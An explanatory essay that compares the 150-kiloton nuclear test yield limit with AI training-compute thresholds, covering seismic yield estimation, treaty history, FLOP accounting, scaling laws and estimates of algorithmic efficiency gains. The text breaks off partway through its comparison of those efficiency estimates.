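# Nuclear yield limits and AI training-compute thresholds: why one number held and the other loses meaning

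## What a threshold measures

Nuclear yield limits and AI training-compute thresholds are both rules based on a measurable quantity. A yield limit caps the energy that one nuclear explosion may release. A training-compute threshold triggers duties, or in some proposals a prohibition, for AI models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and a 2023 American executive order, no longer in force, set one of 10^26.

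In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) define a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity receives more scrutiny. They add that the quantity is usually a proxy. Lawmakers care about risk but cannot measure it directly, so they write the law in terms of something they can measure. The threshold is useful only while that quantity keeps its relation to the risk.

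### Yield

Yield is the energy a nuclear explosion releases as blast, heat and radiation. The usual unit is the kiloton, named after the energy released by a thousand tonnes of TNT. Because the energy of real TNT is awkward to measure, the kiloton is defined by convention as 10^12 calories, or about 4.2 trillion joules. A 150-kiloton explosion releases about 630 trillion joules.

Weapon designers can learn to get the same yield from a lighter device, which matters a lot when it has to fit on a missile. But 150 kilotons is the same amount of energy no matter who built the device or when.

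### Training compute

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model processes text in small pieces called tokens and predicts each next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. Each addition or multiplication in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs.

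The total number of operations is easy to confuse with the number per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about ten thousand of these chips a year, and longer in practice, because chips in a large cluster rarely reach their rated speed.

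Developers can also work out the total from the design of the model, without looking at the chips. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the rule of thumb that most of the field still uses. For every token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N for a model with N parameters. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost, 4N. The sum is 6N operations per token, and for D tokens

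C ≈ 6ND.

The rule leaves out the extra computation needed for processing long passages at once, which is a small share of the total in large models.

Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12), or about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and *UberWeb* (2026) lists the same figure. That is roughly a sixth of the European threshold.

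Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so for them N must be the number of active parameters. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and its developers trained it on 17 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* uses the active count and puts the model's training compute at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion by mistake would give 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold.

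So the unit is as definite as the kiloton, but the total depends on which stages of training one counts. After pretraining, the main stage, developers refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and is rewarded for good ones. Heim and Koessler proposed counting pretraining alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. Later papers treat reinforcement learning in different ways. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates it separately, adding up the compute used to generate answers, check them against a reference model and update parameters. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, excludes it from its own figure and warns that its figures for other models cover different stages. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose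 AI models* (2025) allow for some of this variation by accepting any estimation method accurate to within 30%.

A 30% error in measuring training compute hardly matters when the European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The link between the number of operations and what a model can do is a bigger problem.

### From compute to capability

More compute allows for a larger model, more training text, or both. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models across a wide range of sizes and measured the loss, the average error in predicting text. It fell smoothly, as a power law. With compute split optimally between model size and data, the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or roughly 0.89. That is a reduction of only 11%, but small improvements in prediction tend to go with visible improvements in what a model can do.

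Explanations for why the loss behaves this way are still theoretical. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) offers the intuition that a model learns an approximate copy of the patterns in its data. On this view, the model's capacity limits how fine the copy can be, as do numerical precision and the quality of the training procedure. Liu proposes a more specific mechanism in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*. A model has to represent many more features of language than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Widening the model reduces the interference, and adding layers averages out some of the remaining error.

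According to Heim and Koessler, compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is tight. An ability can seem to appear suddenly while loss falls gradually, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk, but still favour it for a first sorting of models because a developer can calculate it before training begins. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point about timing, noting that a model can be tested only once it exists and that its effects on the public appear only after its release.

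The curve that links compute to capability also holds only for a particular set of methods. With a better architecture, a better training procedure or cleaner data, researchers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, or a higher one with the same number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares two OpenAI models in its newsletter, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. Training them took about the same compute, but the newer model scores substantially higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

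### Effective compute and the formula for a falling requirement

Effective compute puts both kinds of improvement on one scale. It is a model's training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over the methods of a reference year. If methods have become ten times as efficient, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, because the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to reach the same performance. The number means little until you specify how performance is measured. As Heim and Koessler point out, a gain measured by prediction error need not equal a gain measured by exam scores.

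The same idea gives the formula on which much of the later argument turns. Suppose that some capability needs T operations today, and that efficiency improves by a factor g each year. After t years one operation does the work of g^t of today's operations, so a run of C operations has an effective compute of C × g^t. The run reaches the capability when C × g^t = T, that is, when

C = T / g^t.

With g = 3, the gain over four years is 3^4 = 81. A capability that needed 10^26 operations at the start then needs about 1.2 × 10^24, less than the Qwen3-8B run in the example above. The result depends strongly on g, as the table shows for three illustrative rates and the same starting requirement.

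| Yearly efficiency gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 2 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| g = 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| g = 10 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^22 |

Epoch AI estimates that the real rate is several-fold a year, with very wide uncertainty. The formula also simplifies in two ways that matter for law. First, it applies one g to runs of every size, although Epoch AI notes that some innovations bring larger gains in larger runs. Second, it assumes that all laboratories have the same methods. Some have better algorithms and data than others, so a requirement that has fallen to 10^24 for the best laboratories may still be much higher for the others.

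Yield has no counterpart to g. Nothing a weapons laboratory discovers can make one kiloton do the work of three.

### Filters and ceilings

Whether a training-compute threshold should move, and in which direction, depends on its purpose. Some thresholds are filters, which select models for reporting or closer examination but forbid nothing by themselves. Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds should mostly serve as an "initial filter" before proper testing. Other thresholds are ceilings, which nobody may cross.

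A fixed compute threshold meant to cover only the leading models will cover more models each year as training runs grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the median reaches 81. These counts are worldwide, and fewer models may fall under any one country's law. When tested on earlier years, the method produced intervals that contained the true counts, though it was based on only a few years of data.

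Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the field and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median number covered stays at 14 to 16 new models a year. A steady number suits a regulator with a fixed staff, which explains why there is pressure to raise a threshold used as a filter. Cheaper hardware adds to that pressure because more firms can afford to reach a fixed threshold, although Heim and Koessler stress that it does not change what a model at that threshold can do.

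A ceiling meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach has to fall over time. If the capability needed T operations when the law was new, a ceiling fixed just below T soon permits runs that reach it, and only a ceiling that falls along with T / g^t continues to exclude them. *Certified Safe* (2024) put the cost of training a model with the capabilities then implied by 10^26 FLOP at over $150 million, and projected that better algorithms and cheaper computation would together reduce it to $1 million by 2028, a drop by a factor of about 3.5 each year. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper bound on how fast a ceiling needs to fall, because a society that improves its defenses may be able to tolerate a capability that was once too dangerous.

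They describe the opposing pressures as a possible dilemma for regulators. The dilemma is severe when a single threshold has to serve as both filter and ceiling. Suppose both start at 10^26. The filter rises fourfold a year, the long-run growth rate that Heim and Koessler report for training runs, and the ceiling falls by a factor of three a year. After four years the filter would be about 2.6 × 10^28 and the ceiling about 1.2 × 10^24, roughly 20,000 times lower.

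### Event caps

An event cap limits the size of a single event, such as one nuclear test or one training run. Other limits apply to stocks, such as the number of warheads a state holds or chips a company owns. The 2023 US executive order included a stock threshold alongside its threshold for models. It required owners to report computing clusters that could perform more than a certain number of operations per second, regardless of how they used them.

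A cap on the size of each event does not by itself limit the number of events. A state could set off any number of explosions just under a yield limit, and a company could train any number of models just under a compute threshold. The cap also needs a rule for where one event ends and the next begins. An explosion is over almost at once, but a training run can pause for months, resume on other machines, or start from the parameters of a finished model. In that last case, the European Commission's guidelines add the compute used to produce those parameters to the new total.

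## The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which set the 150-kiloton limit in 1974, is the simplest form of event cap. The limit is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A 1963 treaty had already ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so a cap on underground tests covered every weapon test the two countries could still legally carry out.

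### How the two governments arrived at 150

Early in 1974, Soviet diplomats were pressing for a complete ban on nuclear tests. American officials resisted, partly because they doubted they could verify a ban and partly because they worried about the reliability of their stockpile. In March, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko agreed to seek a ban on explosions above a yield to be decided later. Delegations in Moscow then wrote a treaty in five weeks, as the American deputy negotiator Edward Ifft recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, but left the number to the July summit between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev. Roland Timerbaev, Ifft's Soviet counterpart, writes in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that he expected 100, 200 or 300 kilotons. A limit that allowed one-megaton (1,000-kiloton) tests would have been hard to justify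 to other countries.

According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow for the summit. Before the Soviet side could answer, Kissinger learned overnight that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger would accept nothing below 150, and he raised the offer to match. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit records Kissinger telling the two leaders that the American side had proposed 150 kilotons and a single threshold.

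Van der Vink and Paine think 150 kilotons was chosen because it restricted the American weapons programme so little. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage. Large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, so the United States could no longer hold them there, while the Soviet Union had an isolated site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Ease of monitoring does not explain the choice, because seismic stations outside the testing country could readily monitor all three levels. The number therefore came from what each side's testors could accept, since weapons physics has no boundary at 150 kilotons.

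In *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (June 1974), the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission asked for room to modernise American nuclear forces and certify deployed ones. They also wanted the limit expressed as a seismic magnitude of 5.8, with an annual quota of five tests. The leaders chose a yield limit instead.

### A delayed start and a companion treaty

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty on 3 July 1974, but the ban applied only to tests after 31 March 1976, as NZPA-Reuter's *Moscow arms pact limited in scope* reported from the summit. The delay left time to negotiate a second treaty, on peaceful explosions. It also gave both weapons programmes almost two years to test above the coming limit, and American designers used it to test prototypes at roughly two to seven times that limit. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests and about a dozen American tests above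 150 kilotons from 1972 to 1976.

Peaceful explosions were a serious gap in the limit, because weapon designers could learn something from any of them. Soviet engineers used nuclear charges to dig canals, put out oil-well fires and create underground storage for gas, and they set off 124 in all. The negotiators saw no reliable way to judge an explosion's purpose, so they classified explosions by location. Each country declared its weapon test sites. Any explosion at those sites counted as a weapon test, and all others counted as peaceful.

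The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 28 May 1976, set the same 150-kiloton limit for each individual peaceful explosion. Because digging a canal takes a row of charges that explode together, the treaty also allowed group explosions with a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons, provided that no charge in the group exceeded 150 kilotons and that inspectors could visit the site to check. Neither country made much use of these rules, because both lost interest in large peaceful explosions.

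Designers cannot predict the yield of a new device exactly, and one meant to release 145 kilotons may release 155. The two governments therefore had an understanding that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, though they would be a reason for consultations. This let both countries test close to the limit without risking a diplomatic crisis over every miscalculation.

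Neither treaty came into force for another fourteen years. President Carter withdrew both from the Senate because he wanted to go straight to a complete ban. The two countries said they would observe the 150-kiloton limit anyway, and they did so without the data meant to support it. The original protocol required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of two past tests for every geologically distinct part of its test sites, but only upon ratification, and the exchange did not happen until June 1988. Meanwhile, senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough.

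### Estimating yield from seismic waves

Without access to the test site, the best evidence of an explosion's yield is the ground motion that it causes far away. Seismologists mainly used P waves, compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth and usually arrive first. From the height of the P wave at many stations they calculate an average magnitude m, which is a logarithmic measure. They then convert it to yield with a formula of the form

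m = a + b log Y,

where Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. The United States took its constants from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and kept them secret. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, worked out a public version from declassified Nevada yields. For large explosions it comes to

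m = 3.96 + 0.8 log Y.

A 150-kiloton explosion in Nevada should therefore have a magnitude of about 5.7. But an error of only 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a third.

The constants also depend on where the explosion happens. Nevada lies in a geologically young region with hot, perhaps partly molten, rock beneath it, and this rock absorbs much of the energy of a passing P wave. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the wave well. The same explosion therefore looks larger when it happens in Kazakhstan. To correct for this, seismologists add a term B, the site bias:

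m = 3.96 + 0.8 log Y + B.

Anyone who leaves B out overestimates the yield by a factor of 10^(1.25B).

American officials had an early warning from Longshot, an 80-kiloton test they conducted in 1965 on an island off Alaska, where the rock is also cold. The Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual figure. With the constants above, that error corresponds to a bias of about 0.46.

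### The accusations of cheating

After the limit took effect, the largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk rose from magnitude 5.8 to 6.2 within a few years. The table shows how the yield estimated from a magnitude of 6.2 depends on the assumed bias. The last column gives the yield an analyst would calculate with each correction for a test of exactly 150 kilotons, assuming the true bias is 0.45.

| Correction for site bias | Estimated yield at magnitude 6.2 | Apparent yield of a true 150-kiloton test |
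|---|---|---|
| None | 630 kt | 550 kt |
| 0.20 | 355 kt | 310 kt |
| 0.35 | 230 kt | 200 kt |
| 0.45 | 173 kt | 150 kt |

In 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well above the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. A year later the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that its formula needed a bias correction. But the panel wanted to be sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, so it recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. Evernden and Marsh give the official correction as 0.2 magnitude units, which would still make a Soviet test exactly at the limit appear to be twice the limit. From 1981 to 1990, the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

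Several independent lines of evidence pointed to a larger correction. Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, are largely unaffected by the hot rock deep under Nevada, so yields estimated from them need little or no correction for the site. Evernden and Marsh compared yields estimated from P waves and Rayleigh waves for 33 Soviet explosions. The uncorrected P-wave yields were three to four times as large. The two sets of yields agreed after correcting for a bias of about 0.35 at Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 at Semipalatinsk. P-wave travel times to Semipalatinsk, which also depend on how hot the rock is, separately gave a bias of 0.45.

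Soviet warhead yields provided another check on the bias. Based on non-seismic evidence, the CIA believed that new Soviet missile warheads had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. With a bias of 0.2, the five tests that best fitted those warheads had estimated yields of 600 to 800 kilotons, a range for which the Soviet Union had no known warhead. With a bias of 0.35, the estimates fell to 400 to 500 kilotons, within the CIA's range.

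Even with the larger correction, the five largest tests at Semipalatinsk since 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons, slightly over the limit. Evernden and Marsh doubted that this meant cheating, since an extra 25 kilotons gives a tester no technical advantage. The formula is also too imprecise to rule out a measurement error, and raising the bias by another 0.05 would bring the average down to about 150. In internal studies, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, which had no obvious reason to be lenient, also found no evidence of Soviet cheating.

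Even when a country complies, some yield estimates should be expected to exceed the limit. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, random error will put about half of the estimates above that figure. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study for Congress, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had a best estimate above the limit. When seismologists applied the same methods to American tests, about as many also came out above the limit.

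Defense officials also misread the size of the random error. Analysts described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Officials told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But as van der Vink and Paine point out, a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 or below. If the errors are independent, the chance of this happening in two such tests is about one in 1,600. A government planning to cheat also could not know in advance whether the estimate would be too high or too low. It might test at 200 kilotons and have the yield estimated at 250.

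Analysts could also have reduced the random error by combining estimates from different kinds of waves. If n independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of two, their combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of 2^(1/√n), or about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three.

The dispute shows why it mattered that the leaders had set the limit as a yield rather than a magnitude. With Evernden and Marsh's constants, the Pentagon's proposed limit of magnitude 5.8 would have allowed about 200 kilotons in Nevada but only about 55 at Semipalatinsk. A kiloton was the same amount of energy at both sites, so the disagreement was over how to measure it, and better measurement could end it.

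### Measurement at the test site

President Reagan rejected seismic methods as too inaccurate and asked for a new protocol based on a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. The expanding shock wave from the explosion crushes and short-circuits the cable, and equipment on the surface records how quickly the intact part gets shorter. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so engineers can calculate the yield from this rate. They call the method hydrodynamic measurement because rock so close to a nuclear explosion behaves like a fluid.

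CORRTEX is sensitive to small errors in measuring distance. At a given time after the explosion, the radius of the shock wave is roughly proportional to the sixth root of the yield, so doubling the yield moves the wave only about an eighth further out. An error of one metre in the distance to the cable therefore shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the 150-kiloton limit. The Reagan administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods could be about as accurate once the Soviet test sites had been calibrated with a few explosions of known yield.

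In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured an explosion on the other's territory. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a test on 17 August, and an American team went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September. The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans because CORRTEX measured their explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. Washington had called this kind of instrument unreliable. American officials said the true yield was clearly below 150 kilotons, and the readings were consistent with that, since both lay within CORRTEX's stated margin of error.

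The experiment gave each side a direct measurement at the other's site, which it could use to calibrate its seismic formulas. In 1989, a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. For four of them, seismologists had recordings from Norway of another type of wave, which travels through the Earth's crust. All four measurements fell within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields, as good as the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. In its February 1990 report on Soviet compliance, an annual publication, the Bush administration no longer called the violations "likely" and wrote instead that past evidence had suggested some tests above the limit. Ifft writes that, to his knowledge, no one yet knows whether any Soviet test exceeded 150 kilotons, or how often American tests did so by accident.

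The two treaties entered into force with new protocols on 11 December 1990. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), the protocols provided for on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and seismic and hydrodynamic measurement of those above 50 kilotons. Soviet monitors observed two American tests under the new rules. The Soviet Union had already conducted its last test on 24 October, so American monitors never observed a Soviet test under those rules.

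Van der Vink and Paine argue that the long dispute was partly deliberate. CORRTEX works only when the tester announces a test and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it is useless for catching secret tests under a complete ban. They say officials who wanted to keep testing could insist on CORRTEX to appear to make progress while putting off a ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured a ban, but the two also cite a former deputy assistant secretary of defense from the other side of the debate, who wrote shortly after leaving the Pentagon in 1988 that some officials regarded the technique's limitations as virtues for this reason.

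### The same yield with a greater military value

While officials argued over whether tests stayed below 150 kilotons, engineers were changing what a 150-kiloton warhead could do. The effect is clearest for a hardened target such as an underground missile silo. A warhead destroys the silo if it explodes within some distance R, where the blast is strong enough to break it. That distance grows with the cube root of the yield. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius around the aim point within which half of the warheads land. If the misses scatter evenly in all directions in the usual bell-shaped way, one warhead destroys the silo with probability

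P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²).

Only the ratio of R to CEP matters. Since R is proportional to Y^(1/3), a warhead's lethality against hard targets is proportional to

Y^(2/3) / CEP².

Y^(2/3) is 100 for a one-megaton warhead and about 28 for a 150-kiloton one. But halving the miss distance multiplies lethality by four, which brings the smaller warhead to 113, slightly more than the larger one. If the megaton warhead has a 50% chance of destroying a particular silo, a 150-kiloton warhead with the same accuracy has an 18% chance. Halving its average miss distance raises that chance to 54%.

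Against a silo, halving a missile's miss distance is as effective as increasing its yield eightfold. The yield needed to destroy a silo therefore falls as missiles become more accurate, much as the compute needed for an AI capability falls as training methods improve. Van der Vink and Paine write that by 1990 better missile accuracy had made high-yield tests less important, which also reduced the importance of the treaty, whose value for arms control was already marginal.

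The comparison applies only to some targets. Against a city, which is much larger than the typical miss distance, extra accuracy adds little, and yield still determines how much a warhead destroys. The treaty also did not regulate the work that improved accuracy. Engineers could test guidance systems on missiles without nuclear warheads, so no limit on nuclear explosions would have stopped them.

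### Testing large warheads below the limit

Both countries also kept warheads with yields well above 150 kilotons, and designers could still work on them under the treaty. Most strategic warheads have two stages. A nuclear explosion in the first stage, the primary, sends out x-rays that compress and ignite thermonuclear fuel in the second. Evernden and Marsh infer from the pattern of yields in the two test programmes that primaries in both countries released at most 10 to 30 kilotons. Designers could therefore test any primary at its full yield.

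Richard Wagner, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, told Congress that the primary was the best indicator of whether a weapon would work, and that testing it gave reasonable assurance about the design at full yield. The treaty also allowed a test of the primary together with an altered second stage, as long as the total yield stayed below the limit. In the late 1960s, representatives of the weapons laboratories had gone further, saying that they could scale up to full yield without testing above 10 or 20 kilotons. They had an interest in that claim, because seismologists had just learned to identify explosions of about that size and the laboratories were arguing that this was not good enough to police a ban.

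The record of actual weapons is less clear. In 1987 Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, testified about the B83 bomb and the warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles, three new American weapons that entered service years after the limit took effect. He said that the laboratories had obtained enough data from high-yield tests just before the deadline to certify the weapons' yields, and he assumed that Soviet designers had done the same. Two years' notice had let designers collect the results they needed for the next generation of weapons, so these weapons do not show that reduced-yield tests were enough by themselves.

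The limit seems to have done little to hinder later warhead design. Evernden and Marsh found that the pattern of Soviet tests in 1976–80 resembled that of American tests in 1965–69, and the Soviet pattern in 1981–85 resembled the American one in 1976–80, apart from the missing large explosions. They took this as a sign that Soviet warheads were becoming more sophisticated along the same path as American ones, five to ten years behind. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the treaties "have not prevented the development of new types of warheads and bombs".

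To stop new designs, a limit would have had to be low enough to interfere with testing primaries. Harold Agnew, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote in 1977 that he did not believe tests below five or ten kilotons could do much to improve strategic forces. By that standard, the 150-kiloton limit was at least fifteen times too high.

### What the limit restrained

The treaty ended very large tests. High-magnitude Soviet explosions stopped in 1976, and Evernden and Marsh's reconstruction shows no American test above 150 kilotons after that date. Ifft calls the limit a real constraint because both countries had so often tested above it. Designers could no longer test a new high-yield warhead at full strength. Because they had data from before 1976, they could manage without such tests for one generation of weapons. The loss might have mattered more for the next generation, but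 both countries stopped testing before anyone could find out.

The treaty text, which the disarmament network PNND reproduces, obliged both countries to keep underground tests "to a minimum" and to continue negotiating an end to all of them, but it set no limit on their number. Between the start of the yield limit in 1976 and ratification in 1990, the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278, together roughly one every ten days.

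Separate decisions ended testing. Mikhail Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium in October 1991, which Boris Yeltsin continued, and the US Congress imposed one in 1992. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty followed in 1996. It has still not entered into force, but its signatories are complying with it, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons. In late 2025, the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, as Lederer reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at divisive time* (2026). If they do, the 150-kiloton limit will again cap the size of their tests.

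## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

A regulator needs to know g, the factor by which efficiency grows each year, to lower a ceiling on training compute at the right speed. Published estimates of g range from about 3 to 60, so after two years the ceilings implied by the lowest and highest estimates would differ by a factor of 400. By comparison, the long dispute over Soviet test yields concerned a factor of about two.

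### The historical baseline

The most widely used figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected test results for more than 400 language models and used the 231 for which they had enough information, published between 2012 and 2023. Each model had a score for perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss, on at least one of three standard collections of text, the Penn Treebank and two taken from Wikipedia.

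Their starting point was a scaling law from 2022 that relates the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the error that remains even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text completely. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the training text grows. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with effective quantities that increase with the year of publication Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

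N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)).

If a is positive, a model published a year later performs as if it had more parameters than it has. If b is positive, it performs as if it had been trained on more data. The fit finds the values of a and b that best explain the scores. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates sum to the growth rate of effective compute. If effective parameters doubled every 28 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.4 months, because 1/28 + 1/12 = 1/8.4.

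Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this model and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4. Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar halving time, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

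Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient. Ho and colleagues warn against taking this figure literally. No pair of models in their data shows a gain close to that size, and they found no compelling evidence that very small models trained with modern methods could match much larger ones.

The fit also assumes, as the formula does, that all laboratories have equally good methods. Parker Whitfill, an economist, pointed out that this can bias the result in either direction. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, the study's first author, later called the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", because the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

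### Estimates from newer models

The 2024 study covers only pretraining and ends before the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Later studies measure capability by benchmark scores, which also reflect improvements made after pretraining.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also led by Ho, combines many tests to put models on a common capability scale. It assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, plus a term for the quality of the methods. Estimating the slope requires models that differ in size but share the same methods, and the main estimate uses just 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama family. It finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold a year, with intervals ranging from 2 to 50 depending on the family. A different statistical fit gives 20. A more direct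 check, which looked for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute, gave values from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. The study treats this check as unreliable because it had so few models.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, relied mainly on the direct method. He used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each score threshold (5, 10, 15 and so on), he found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line through those points shows how fast the compute needed for that score fell per year.

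The median of these slopes is a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by how much Scher trusted each threshold gives 57, the source of the "60×" in the title. The individual slopes range from 2 a year at a score of 50 to about 30,000 a year at a score of 45. The slope at 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released a model in the same band with an estimated tenth or so of the compute, a difference too large to come from a week of technical progress. Leaving out the 45 threshold alone would lower the weighted average from 57 to about 25 but hardly change the median, so the median is the better summary of these data.

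Scher also compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one outperformed the older with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to a fall in required compute of about 40-fold a year. But it did so by writing much longer answers, which took more compute per question, so some of the computation had moved from training to use.

Scher weighed his results against earlier work and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 20 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A commenter called the method unreliable but still forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year for one capability level. In February 2026, Ho gave a best guess of a 10-fold fall per year in Epoch AI's newsletter, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He added that his guess might change from day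 to day.

### Why the estimates differ

The last column of the table converts each estimate into the time the compute requirement takes to fall tenfold, which is the ratio between the American and European thresholds.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss, pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 28 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Combined benchmark scale | 6 | 15 months |
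| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training, judgement | 10 | 12 months |
| Scher, median | Benchmark index, cheapest models | 16 | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Benchmark index, cheapest models | 57 | 7 months |

Much of the spread arises because the estimates measure different things. The low figure is based on how well a model predicts ordinary text after pretraining. Benchmark scores also rise when developers teach a model to reason or use tools. An estimate cited in Epoch AI's newsletter says that the gain from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress, because developers train for widely reported tests and test questions sometimes leak into training data. Scher's index also includes recent tests of skills that developers were not yet trying to teach in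 2023.

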